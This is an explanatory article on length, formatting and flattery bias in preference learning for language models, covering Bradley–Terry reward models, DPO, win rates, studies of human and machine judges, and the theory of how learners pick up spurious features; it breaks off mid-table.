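# Length and style bias in preference learning, and whether win-rate objectives correct for it

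## How pairwise judgments train a language model

Preference learning trains a language model from comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the ones picked. Developers apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text from very large collections. They use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than composing a good one.

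Judges are known to prefer longer answers, tidy formatting, a confident tone and flattery, sometimes regardless of whether the answer is better. A model trained on their choices can learn these biases and exaggerate them. Some researchers propose making the win rate, roughly the share of comparisons a model wins, the explicit goal of training. Whether this would correct the biases or pass them on depends on how the parts of the training process interact.

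### From prompt to label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the judge preferred. Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. One response gives a time and advises cooling the egg in cold water. The other gives the same time and advice, then adds a paragraph on how popular eggs are at breakfast. The judge picks one, and the dataset usually doesn't include the reason.

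*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. The company took most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier models and hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the label for roughly one comparison in four depended on who read it.

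Some labelling interfaces also ask how strongly the judge prefers the winner, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. The winner is better only than the other response in the pair, so both may be wrong or both excellent.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break the source of pairwise preference data into four parts: the distribution of prompts, the distribution of first responses, the distribution of second responses, and the probability that the judge prefers one response to the other. Researchers choose the first three, but the fourth depends on the setting where they collect the labels, and they can only observe it.

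The judge may be a person, a reward model or a language model. People are slow and expensive, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human labels at about $500,000. A reward model learns from earlier labels to score any response, so it can compare two responses by their scores. A general-purpose language model can judge if prompted to compare the two texts and name the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists two advantages of using a language model, that it scales and that it can explain its verdicts. Developers of the newest models have not made public how they divide the labelling between people and machines.

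### Turning comparisons into scores

A label covers one pair, while training needs a verdict on responses that no judge has seen. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for comparisons of any kind, and which also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that every response has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of one beating the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

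$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "beats", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, which is one half when the gap is zero and nearly one when the gap is large and positive.

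Bradley–Terry makes a strong assumption about how preferences fit together. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Under Bradley–Terry the score gaps add, so the odds multiply, and A must beat C at odds of 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.78. Real judges may not follow this rule. Someone might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

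To fit a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset, $y_w$ is the response that won, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the pair's loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points higher, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points lower. Training therefore changes the reward model mostly in response to pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

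This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons can never establish how good a response is in absolute terms. Each score also combines several qualities into one number, without showing how much each contributed. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists these qualities as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's own taste.

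### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, meaning the language model itself, viewed as a distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for this route. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of the high scorers. The goal is

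$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It compares the policy with the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage, by averaging $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on two grounds. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

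This objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so in practice training only approaches the solution.

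The exponential can turn a mild preference among judges into a near-certainty in the policy, even when the reward model makes no error. In the example of A and B, judges prefer A 60% of the time, so the score gap is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either response, then with $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy produces A in 60% of the cases where it produces one of the two, matching the judges' votes. That share rises to 69% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to more than 98% with $\beta = 0.1$, where the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1.

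Multiplying all rewards by some factor has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that factor. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies, because the optimal policy depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their direction.

### Training without a separate reward model

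Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same theoretical optimum by a shorter route. They start from the solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities that two language models give to two texts, and those are easy to compute. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in the place of $\pi^{*}$ and using the same loss as for a reward model gives

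$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as the response's score, which Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser, and a pair gets more weight in the update the more strongly the implicit reward favors the loser. Training needs only the stored pairs, whereas reinforcement learning requires the policy to generate new responses.

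DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same choices, with the policy serving as the reward model, so its derivation does not correct the labels.

### Win rate

The win rate is the average probability that a judge prefers a model's response to one from a chosen opponent. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{WinRate}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big],$$

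where the opponent's distribution $\pi_0$ is the anchor, $y_0$ is a response drawn from it, and $P$ is the judge's probability of preferring $y$. Zhang and Ranganath also consider generalised win rates, which average an increasing function of that probability.

Evaluators estimate a win rate by counting wins. On AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of 805 instructions, the model under test and a fixed opponent each answer every instruction, and a judge picks a winner each time. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which a version of GPT-4 served as both the opponent and the judge. A win rate depends on both the opponent and the judge. In the earlier example, A has a win rate of 60% against B and 78% against C, and a judge with different preferences would produce different numbers.

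### What counts as length bias

Length bias is the effect of a response's length on the judgment when quality stays fixed. It can favor longer or shorter responses. *Penalizing Length* (2025), which studies the automatic scoring of translations, defines it as a response's score minus its true quality, averaged over all responses of a given length. The scorer overrates responses of that length if the difference is positive and underrates them if it is negative. Verbosity bias, an older term from work on language models as judges, refers only to a preference for longer answers that are no clearer or more accurate than shorter ones.

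A judge can prefer a longer answer without being biased. If a user asks how to soft-boil an egg and only the longer reply mentions the cooling water that keeps the yolk from going hard, the judge is right to prefer it. The judge would be wrong to prefer a reply that is longer only because it adds a paragraph about breakfast, since that doesn't help the user cook the egg. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, from information mass, the amount of information in a response, which tends to grow with length but does not increase when the same text is repeated. This distinction helps, but information can be useless to the user, as it is in the paragraph about breakfast.

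*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests this difference with two kinds of pair. In one, the longer response is a padded version of the shorter. In the other, the shorter response is a truncated version of a complete answer. A sound judge should not favor the padded response, but should still choose the complete answer over the truncated one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for reward models, requiring only that length not affect the reward when answers are equally correct. School mathematics suits such tests because a correct solution can be two lines long or twenty.

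Ordinary preference data rarely contain such clean contrasts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that a complete answer often needs elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct, which makes it hard to tell which property the judges were responding to. The right length also varies with the task. A summary should be more concise than a story, so a flat rule against long answers would introduce its own error.

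### Where a bias can enter or grow

Length and style bias can arise in the labels, the learned reward, the optimiser or the measure of success. The labels reflect the judges' tastes, including any not covered by the instructions. The learned reward may then credit length itself when the judges were responding to the content of longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not settle which is right. DPO has the same problem because it learns an implicit reward.

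The optimiser can enlarge a small error, as the calculation with $\beta$ illustrates for a small preference. It also moves the policy towards whatever responses score highest, whereas researchers generally test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, the audit distribution. A reward model that works well on the audit distribution may work badly on the responses the trained policy produces. The measure of success is the last stage and the easiest to overlook. If the judge behind a win rate favours long answers, a model that has only become wordier will appear to have improved. A length-controlled win rate is meant to correct this by estimating what the result would have been had both responses been equally long, but it does not change the labels, the reward or the optimiser.

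## How length and style sway human and machine judges

In many preference datasets, the longer response wins more often than the shorter one. This correlation alone does not show that judges prefer length itself, because longer responses are often more complete, may come from stronger models, and in many cases contain lists and headings.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than their rivals. The annotators seem to have rejected these responses for straying off topic, since the researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the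 left.

Differences between models can also inflate the correlation between a style and winning. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers about 50,000 votes, cast up to June 2026 by members of the British and American public who talked with two anonymous models and chose a winner. A response one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning. When Prolific controlled for the models' general strength, the figure fell to 1.12. More than half of flattery's apparent advantage therefore arose because the more flattering models tended to be stronger overall.

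### Two versions of the same answer

Comparing two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature (a counterfactual pair) rules out most of these alternative explanations. If a judge consistently picks the longer version, length is probably the reason, because the prompt and the substance are the same.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features common in language models' writing: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer might mention "healthy blood pressure" and the jargon-filled one "hemodynamic homeostasis".

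The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it with more of a feature such as length, and then rewrite the result with less of it. They compared only the two rewrites. Lengthening an answer can also change other things, such as its tone or how smoothly a sentence reads, and comparing the original with a longer version would have counted those changes as effects of length. Because both versions were rewritten, these side effects should largely cancel out.

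They did this for 100 prompts per feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, because neutral questions leave little room for flattery. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, which call for specific answers. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

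Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two numbers for each judge and each feature $p$. The first is the skew, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with more of the feature. For a reward model this is

$$\mathrm{Skew}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i') > r(x_i,y_i)\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $y_i'$ is the version with more of the feature, $y_i$ is the version with less, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The ideal skew is not 50%. If people choose the list in nine pairs out of ten, a faithful judge should do so too.

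The second number, the miscalibration rate, is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human majority disagree:

$$\mathrm{Miscal}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i') > r(x_i,y_i)\,\big] - h_i\,\Big|,$$

where $h_i$ is one if the majority chose $y_i'$ and zero otherwise. Both numbers are necessary, because a judge can favour a feature exactly as often as people do and still favour it on the wrong prompts.

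### What people and machines chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. The table shows the models' average skew next to the human skew.

| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
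| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | much less often than the reward models | about 61% |

People rejected the longer version in about two-thirds of pairs, while the reward models usually chose it. The two groups agreed almost completely on structure. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version nearly as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, so comparing only how often each group chose it would miss much of the disagreement.

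Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the models did worse than that on jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement reflects differences among the people themselves. Excluding ties, individual people disagreed with the majority about 22% of the time on average, though this slightly understates human disagreement because each person's vote counted toward the majority. People were most divided on length, where all three judges agreed on only about one pair in six.

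The researchers also calculated the correlation between the amount of each feature and the choice. The average was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so overall the models clearly favored responses with more of these features, while people mildly disfavored them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compared the two responses directly, by contrast differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

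Two weaknesses in the study's design limit what can be concluded from its figures. The length rewrites were supposed to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues print also adds a recommended 30 minutes of daily exercise and a remark about cortisol. Some of the longer versions therefore added information as well as words, and a reward model may have scored them higher for the information. The second weakness is that the human judges for vagueness were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing.

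### Tastes that people share

The agreement on structure suggests that machine judges learned at least one of these preferences from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 response pairs from the Skywork collection and found that when only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. These are raw correlations, so the structured responses may also have been better. They also don't reflect only human taste, since Skywork includes OffsetBias, a dataset whose creators generated attractive but wrong answers to serve as losers.

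*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis among human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models.

Movva and colleagues reached a similar result without deciding in advance which features to look for. They converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about four features out of a possible 32. A language model described each feature in words, based on examples. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant. They applied this method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

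On the Chatbot Arena data, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. The regression controlled for length, so length cannot explain these differences. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the results are correlations, but the results on structure agree with the counterfactual test. They also estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each response one score for all users will tend to favor the majority's preference over theirs.

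Other human preferences depend on where the researchers collected them. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. In PRISM, where annotators were encouraged to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, responses that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so they train on labels that partly contradict one another.

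The human evidence on length is harder to reconcile. In *Style over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) gave human and machine judges deliberately flawed answers, and the judges rated those with factual errors above those that were too short. When Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) adjusted its visitors' votes for length and style, its rankings shifted noticeably. But in Prolific's data, longer answers had no advantage. With model strength held constant, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival had 0.96 times the odds of winning, which turns an even chance into 49%. In their comments, people praised some models for thoroughness but also complained about walls of text from the same models.

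These findings are compatible if people mark down answers that are too short to be useful but see no benefit in extra words once an answer is complete. The date of a study may also matter, because models now write long answers by default, so a test in 2026 mostly compares long answers with longer ones.

Prolific's figures call for some caution because the company sells access to human participants and has an interest in showing that the public judges well. A language model also scored the responses for flattery and substance, so its biases may have affected the scores. Still, by those scores, substance counted for more than flattery. A response one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal had 1.28 times the odds of winning, compared with 1.12 for flattery.

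### When the worse answer looks better

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared versions of the same answer, so a judge had little besides style to base a choice on. A judge fails more seriously if style makes it choose the worse of two answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* with JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 biases and 18 machine judges.

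They started from pairs in which people had already chosen the better response. For biases of style, a language model rewrote both responses, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. In their illustration, a plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 competes with a wordier one that announces a detailed examination of the decimals and then gets the answer wrong. The measure is the bias sensitivity rate,

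$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\text{judgments right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{judgments right before the change}}.$$

Starting from correct judgments helps to separate bias from ignorance, because it excludes cases where the judge couldn't identify the larger number to begin with. If the judge changes a correct verdict after the rewrite, something irrelevant has swayed it.

Length bias overturned 11.2% of correct judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5% by DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% by o4-mini and 66.0% by the much older GPT-3.5. The figure was 73.8% for Auto-J, a model trained specifically to judge, and between 12.5% and 38.2% for the seven reward models. Attractive formatting affected the reward models at least as much, overturning between 20.4% and 50.2% of their correct judgments. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was a poor predictor of how often bias overturned a model's judgments. Two reward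 models both judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but the biases that applied to them overturned 11.4% of one model's correct judgments and 23.3% of the other's.

The rate can overstate the bias of the best judges because it counts only changes from right to wrong. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Much of its rate was due to inconsistency. GPT-3.5 went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

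The way the benchmark was built may have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each rewritten pair and kept only those where its choice matched the original human one, to make sure the better response was still better after the rewrite. Human experts confirmed the order in 97 of a sample of 100 surviving pairs. But only 291 of the 500 length pairs survived, and the discarded ones may include some where padding led Gemini to choose the worse response, which would have been the hardest cases for other machine judges.

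Reward models look worse when tested against votes from real users. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, assembled pairs from Arena in which the human vote went against the more stylish response. Five reward models agreed with the human vote in between 20% and 51% of these pairs. Selecting pairs this way also picks up careless votes, so even an unbiased judge would fall short of its usual accuracy, but the lowest-scoring model preferred the more stylish response in four out of five pairs. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language models used as judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

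### Repairing the judge

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither response had the unwanted feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. The label stayed the same, so in each new pair the response with the feature lost. They fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes adding examples from Chatbot Arena.

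Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all of this gain in agreement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. A single model trained against length, jargon and vagueness together still chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

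The repair slightly increased the reward models' disagreement with people on the other two features. It rose by 4.7 points to 17.3% for structure and by 3.8 points to 44.4% for sycophancy, though both increases could be due to chance. Before the repair, the models chose lists and flattery no more often than people did, and training on the new pairs made them choose both less often.

Zhou and colleagues obtained larger reductions with a similar method. They generated wrong answers that displayed the biases and trained a reward model to score the good answer above all of them at once. For a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the bias sensitivity rate was 9.3%, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. But its accuracy on JudgeBiasBench was 77.2% on the original pairs and 83.7% on pairs rewritten so that the worse response had the biasing feature. A judge that ignored the feature should not be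 more accurate when it is present, so the model had probably learned to treat length, polish or confidence as a sign of a bad answer. That would make it less accurate when the better answer is also longer or more polished.

### Whose bias it is

The preference for structure comes from people. It appears in counterfactual tests and in several independent sets of human votes, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred structure about as strongly as people did. Comparing such a model with its human judges would therefore reveal no error, even where a list makes an answer no better. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark shows that formatting can also make machines choose a worse answer, but it includes no human judges, so it can't show whether people are less susceptible.

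The bias towards jargon and vagueness is found mainly in machine judges. People rejected both when they saw them in isolation. The training data favoured jargon slightly, but far too little to explain the reward models' choices. The evidence is stronger for jargon because the human judges in that case were not involved in the research.

In Prolific's data, people reward flattery a little, and in the counterfactual test they chose the flattering response about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it far more often than people did, but reward models did not. A developer who replaces one kind of machine judge with the other therefore also changes how strongly the judge favors flattery.

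Length bias is the hardest to attribute to either people or machines. People dislike answers that are too short, and a long answer is more likely to be complete, so machine judges may have reasonably learned to prefer length from human choices. But they also prefer longer answers in cases where people choose the shorter one, and that part of the bias is their own. The evidence doesn't settle where the confidence bias comes from, because human preferences differ between datasets, and neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues had people and machines judge the same confident and hesitant answers.

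## How a learner turns a correlation in the labels into a preference

Some stylistic features often win because judges like them, and others because they tend to accompany better answers. The learner (the reward model or, in DPO, the policy itself) receives only the texts and the labels.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives when such a learner puts weight on a feature that has no bearing on quality. The paper concludes that the learner almost always does, even with unlimited data. Its equations support a narrower conclusion, because the weight is zero for one important kind of judge.

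### Causal and spurious features

The analysis uses a simplified, log-linear policy. It represents each response as a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, which might include accuracy, completeness and length. Each feature has one weight, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features. A positive weight on length therefore makes longer responses more likely.

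Each feature is either causal, meaning it helps determine how good a response is, or spurious, meaning it correlates with the labels in the training data but doesn't affect quality. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed wouldn't change people's preferences, so training ideally shouldn't add any weight to spurious features.

Let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since training began, and let $d = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. For a log-linear policy, the DPO loss simplifies to

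$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta^{\top} d)\big].$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Fitting a linear reward model is the same calculation with $\beta = 1$ and starting weights of zero, so the results apply to both.

### From the first step to the optimum

At the start $\theta$ is zero, and the loss treats every pair as a coin toss. The first update moves the weights in the direction of

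$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}(0) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[d].$$

If winners are longer than losers on average, the first step raises the weight on length, whatever the reason for the difference.

Later steps are more discriminating. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for less, and correlated features compete to explain the same labels. To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues replace the logistic curve with a straight line, which is accurate as long as the score gaps $\beta\,\theta^{\top}d$ stay well below one in size. The gradient becomes

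$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^{\top}].$$

The diagonal entries of the second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ measure how much each feature differs between the two responses in a pair. The other entries measure how far differences in one feature go together with differences in another. Training stops changing the weights when the gradient is zero, which gives

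$$\Sigma\,\theta^{*} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

With one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$\theta_s^{*} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The feature can gain weight through two terms in the numerator. Moya and colleagues call the $\mu_s$ term mean bias and the $\Sigma_{cs}$ term correlation leakage. Mean bias arises when winners have more of the feature than losers on average, so the feature helps predict the winner. Correlation leakage arises when the feature is correlated with one that matters, so the fitted model gives weight to both.

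An example shows why the leakage term has a minus sign. Suppose longer answers tend to be more complete and judges like completeness. Winners should then be somewhat longer than losers. If they aren't longer on average, something must be counting against length, so the learner gives length a negative weight.

For example, suppose that $\beta = 1$, completeness and length each have a second moment of 1, their cross-moment is 0.5, and winners exceed losers by 0.2 on completeness. If winners are also longer by 0.15, the weight on length is about 0.13. If winners and losers are equally long, the weight is about −0.27. If winners are longer by exactly 0.1, the weight is zero.

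The formula also explains why a rare feature can acquire a large weight. Suppose that in 1 pair out of 200 only one response has an emoji, that this response wins 90% of the time, and that emojis are unrelated to quality. Both $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are then small, but the weight depends on their ratio, which is the same as if half of all pairs differed in this way. The other 199 pairs don't dilute the effect because they contain no evidence about emojis.

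Zhang, Xiong and colleagues similarly showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that biased pairs making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant formatting bias. A developer who checks a dataset only for its share of biased pairs could easily dismiss so few. The more relevant figure is how lopsided the labels are among the pairs that differ in the feature.

### A judge who ignores the feature

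Moya and colleagues prove that if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero too, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero when the values are picked at random. In their appendix, they acknowledge that the weight is zero if the two terms cancel exactly.

Exact cancellation would be a freak coincidence if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were unrelated. But both come from the same pairs, and the judge's choices connect them. Take two responses in random order and call the difference in their features $z$. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with weights $w$, so that the first response wins with probability $\sigma(w^{\top}z)$. The winner-minus-loser difference is then $z$ with that probability and $-z$ otherwise. Its average is

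$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[(2\sigma(w^{\top}z)-1)\,z\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z z^{\top}]\,w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma\,w,$$

because $2\sigma(a) - 1$ is close to $a/2$ for small $a$. Putting this into the condition for the optimum gives $\Sigma\theta^{*} = \Sigma w/\beta$, and therefore

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{w}{\beta}.$$

The learner recovers the judge's weights, scaled by $1/\beta$. If the judge looks only at causal features, the spurious entries of $w$ are zero, and so are those of $\theta^{*}$. Mean bias and correlation leakage then cancel, even if both are large. In the numerical example, a judge who gives completeness a weight of 0.4 and length a weight of zero produces gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, and the learned weight on length for those gaps was zero.

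The result does not depend on the straight-line approximation. With unlimited data, logistic regression recovers the true weights if the labels follow a logistic model in the features it uses and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. If the feature differences are Gaussian, the labels don't have to follow a logistic model. The learned weights are in the right proportions for any judge whose choices depend only on a weighted sum of the causal features, including one who always picks the better response.

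Even with a sound judge, a learner can end up with some weight on length if training stops early. In the same example, the first step raises the weight on length half as much as the weight on completeness. With small steps, the weight on length peaks at about 0.08, when the weight on completeness is about 0.25, and then falls back towards zero as the weight on completeness approaches 0.4. Developers rarely train preference models to the exact optimum, so some of the weight on length may remain in practice.

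### What breaks the cancellation

The researchers have publicly claimed more than the theorem proves. They have said that ordinary DPO or RLHF will put weight on how good a response looks even with infinite preference data that perfectly match its actual quality. This is wrong for a Bradley–Terry judge and a learner that can observe everything the judge values, but it can be right if one of several other conditions holds.

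In the simplest case, the judge responds to the feature itself. The learned weight is then the judge's weight divided by $\beta$, and the learner has copied a preference the judge really has. Much of the evidence on human and machine judges points to this case.

The learner may also have only a noisy measure of how well an answer would help the user, while the judge can tell. If length correlates with helpfulness, the best available prediction uses both the noisy measure and length. This happens even if the judge is indifferent to length, because the weight on length makes up for what the learner doesn't observe. Other mismatches between the learner and the judge can have a similar effect, such as a limit on the size of the learner's weights that keeps them from reaching the judge's.

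Features can depend on the label itself. If someone builds a dataset by adding lists to the winners, lists predict the winner better than judging the content would. The same happens with length if most winners come from a strong model that writes long answers, unless the learner can detect everything else that makes those answers better.

If two features, such as completeness and length, always change together, the learner cannot tell which one the judge valued.

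Moya and colleagues ran a range of simulations, and most of them meet at least one of these conditions.

| Simulation | Source of the labels and features | Why spurious weight can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Main linear model | A Bradley–Terry judge weighs all the features | The judge responds to spurious features |
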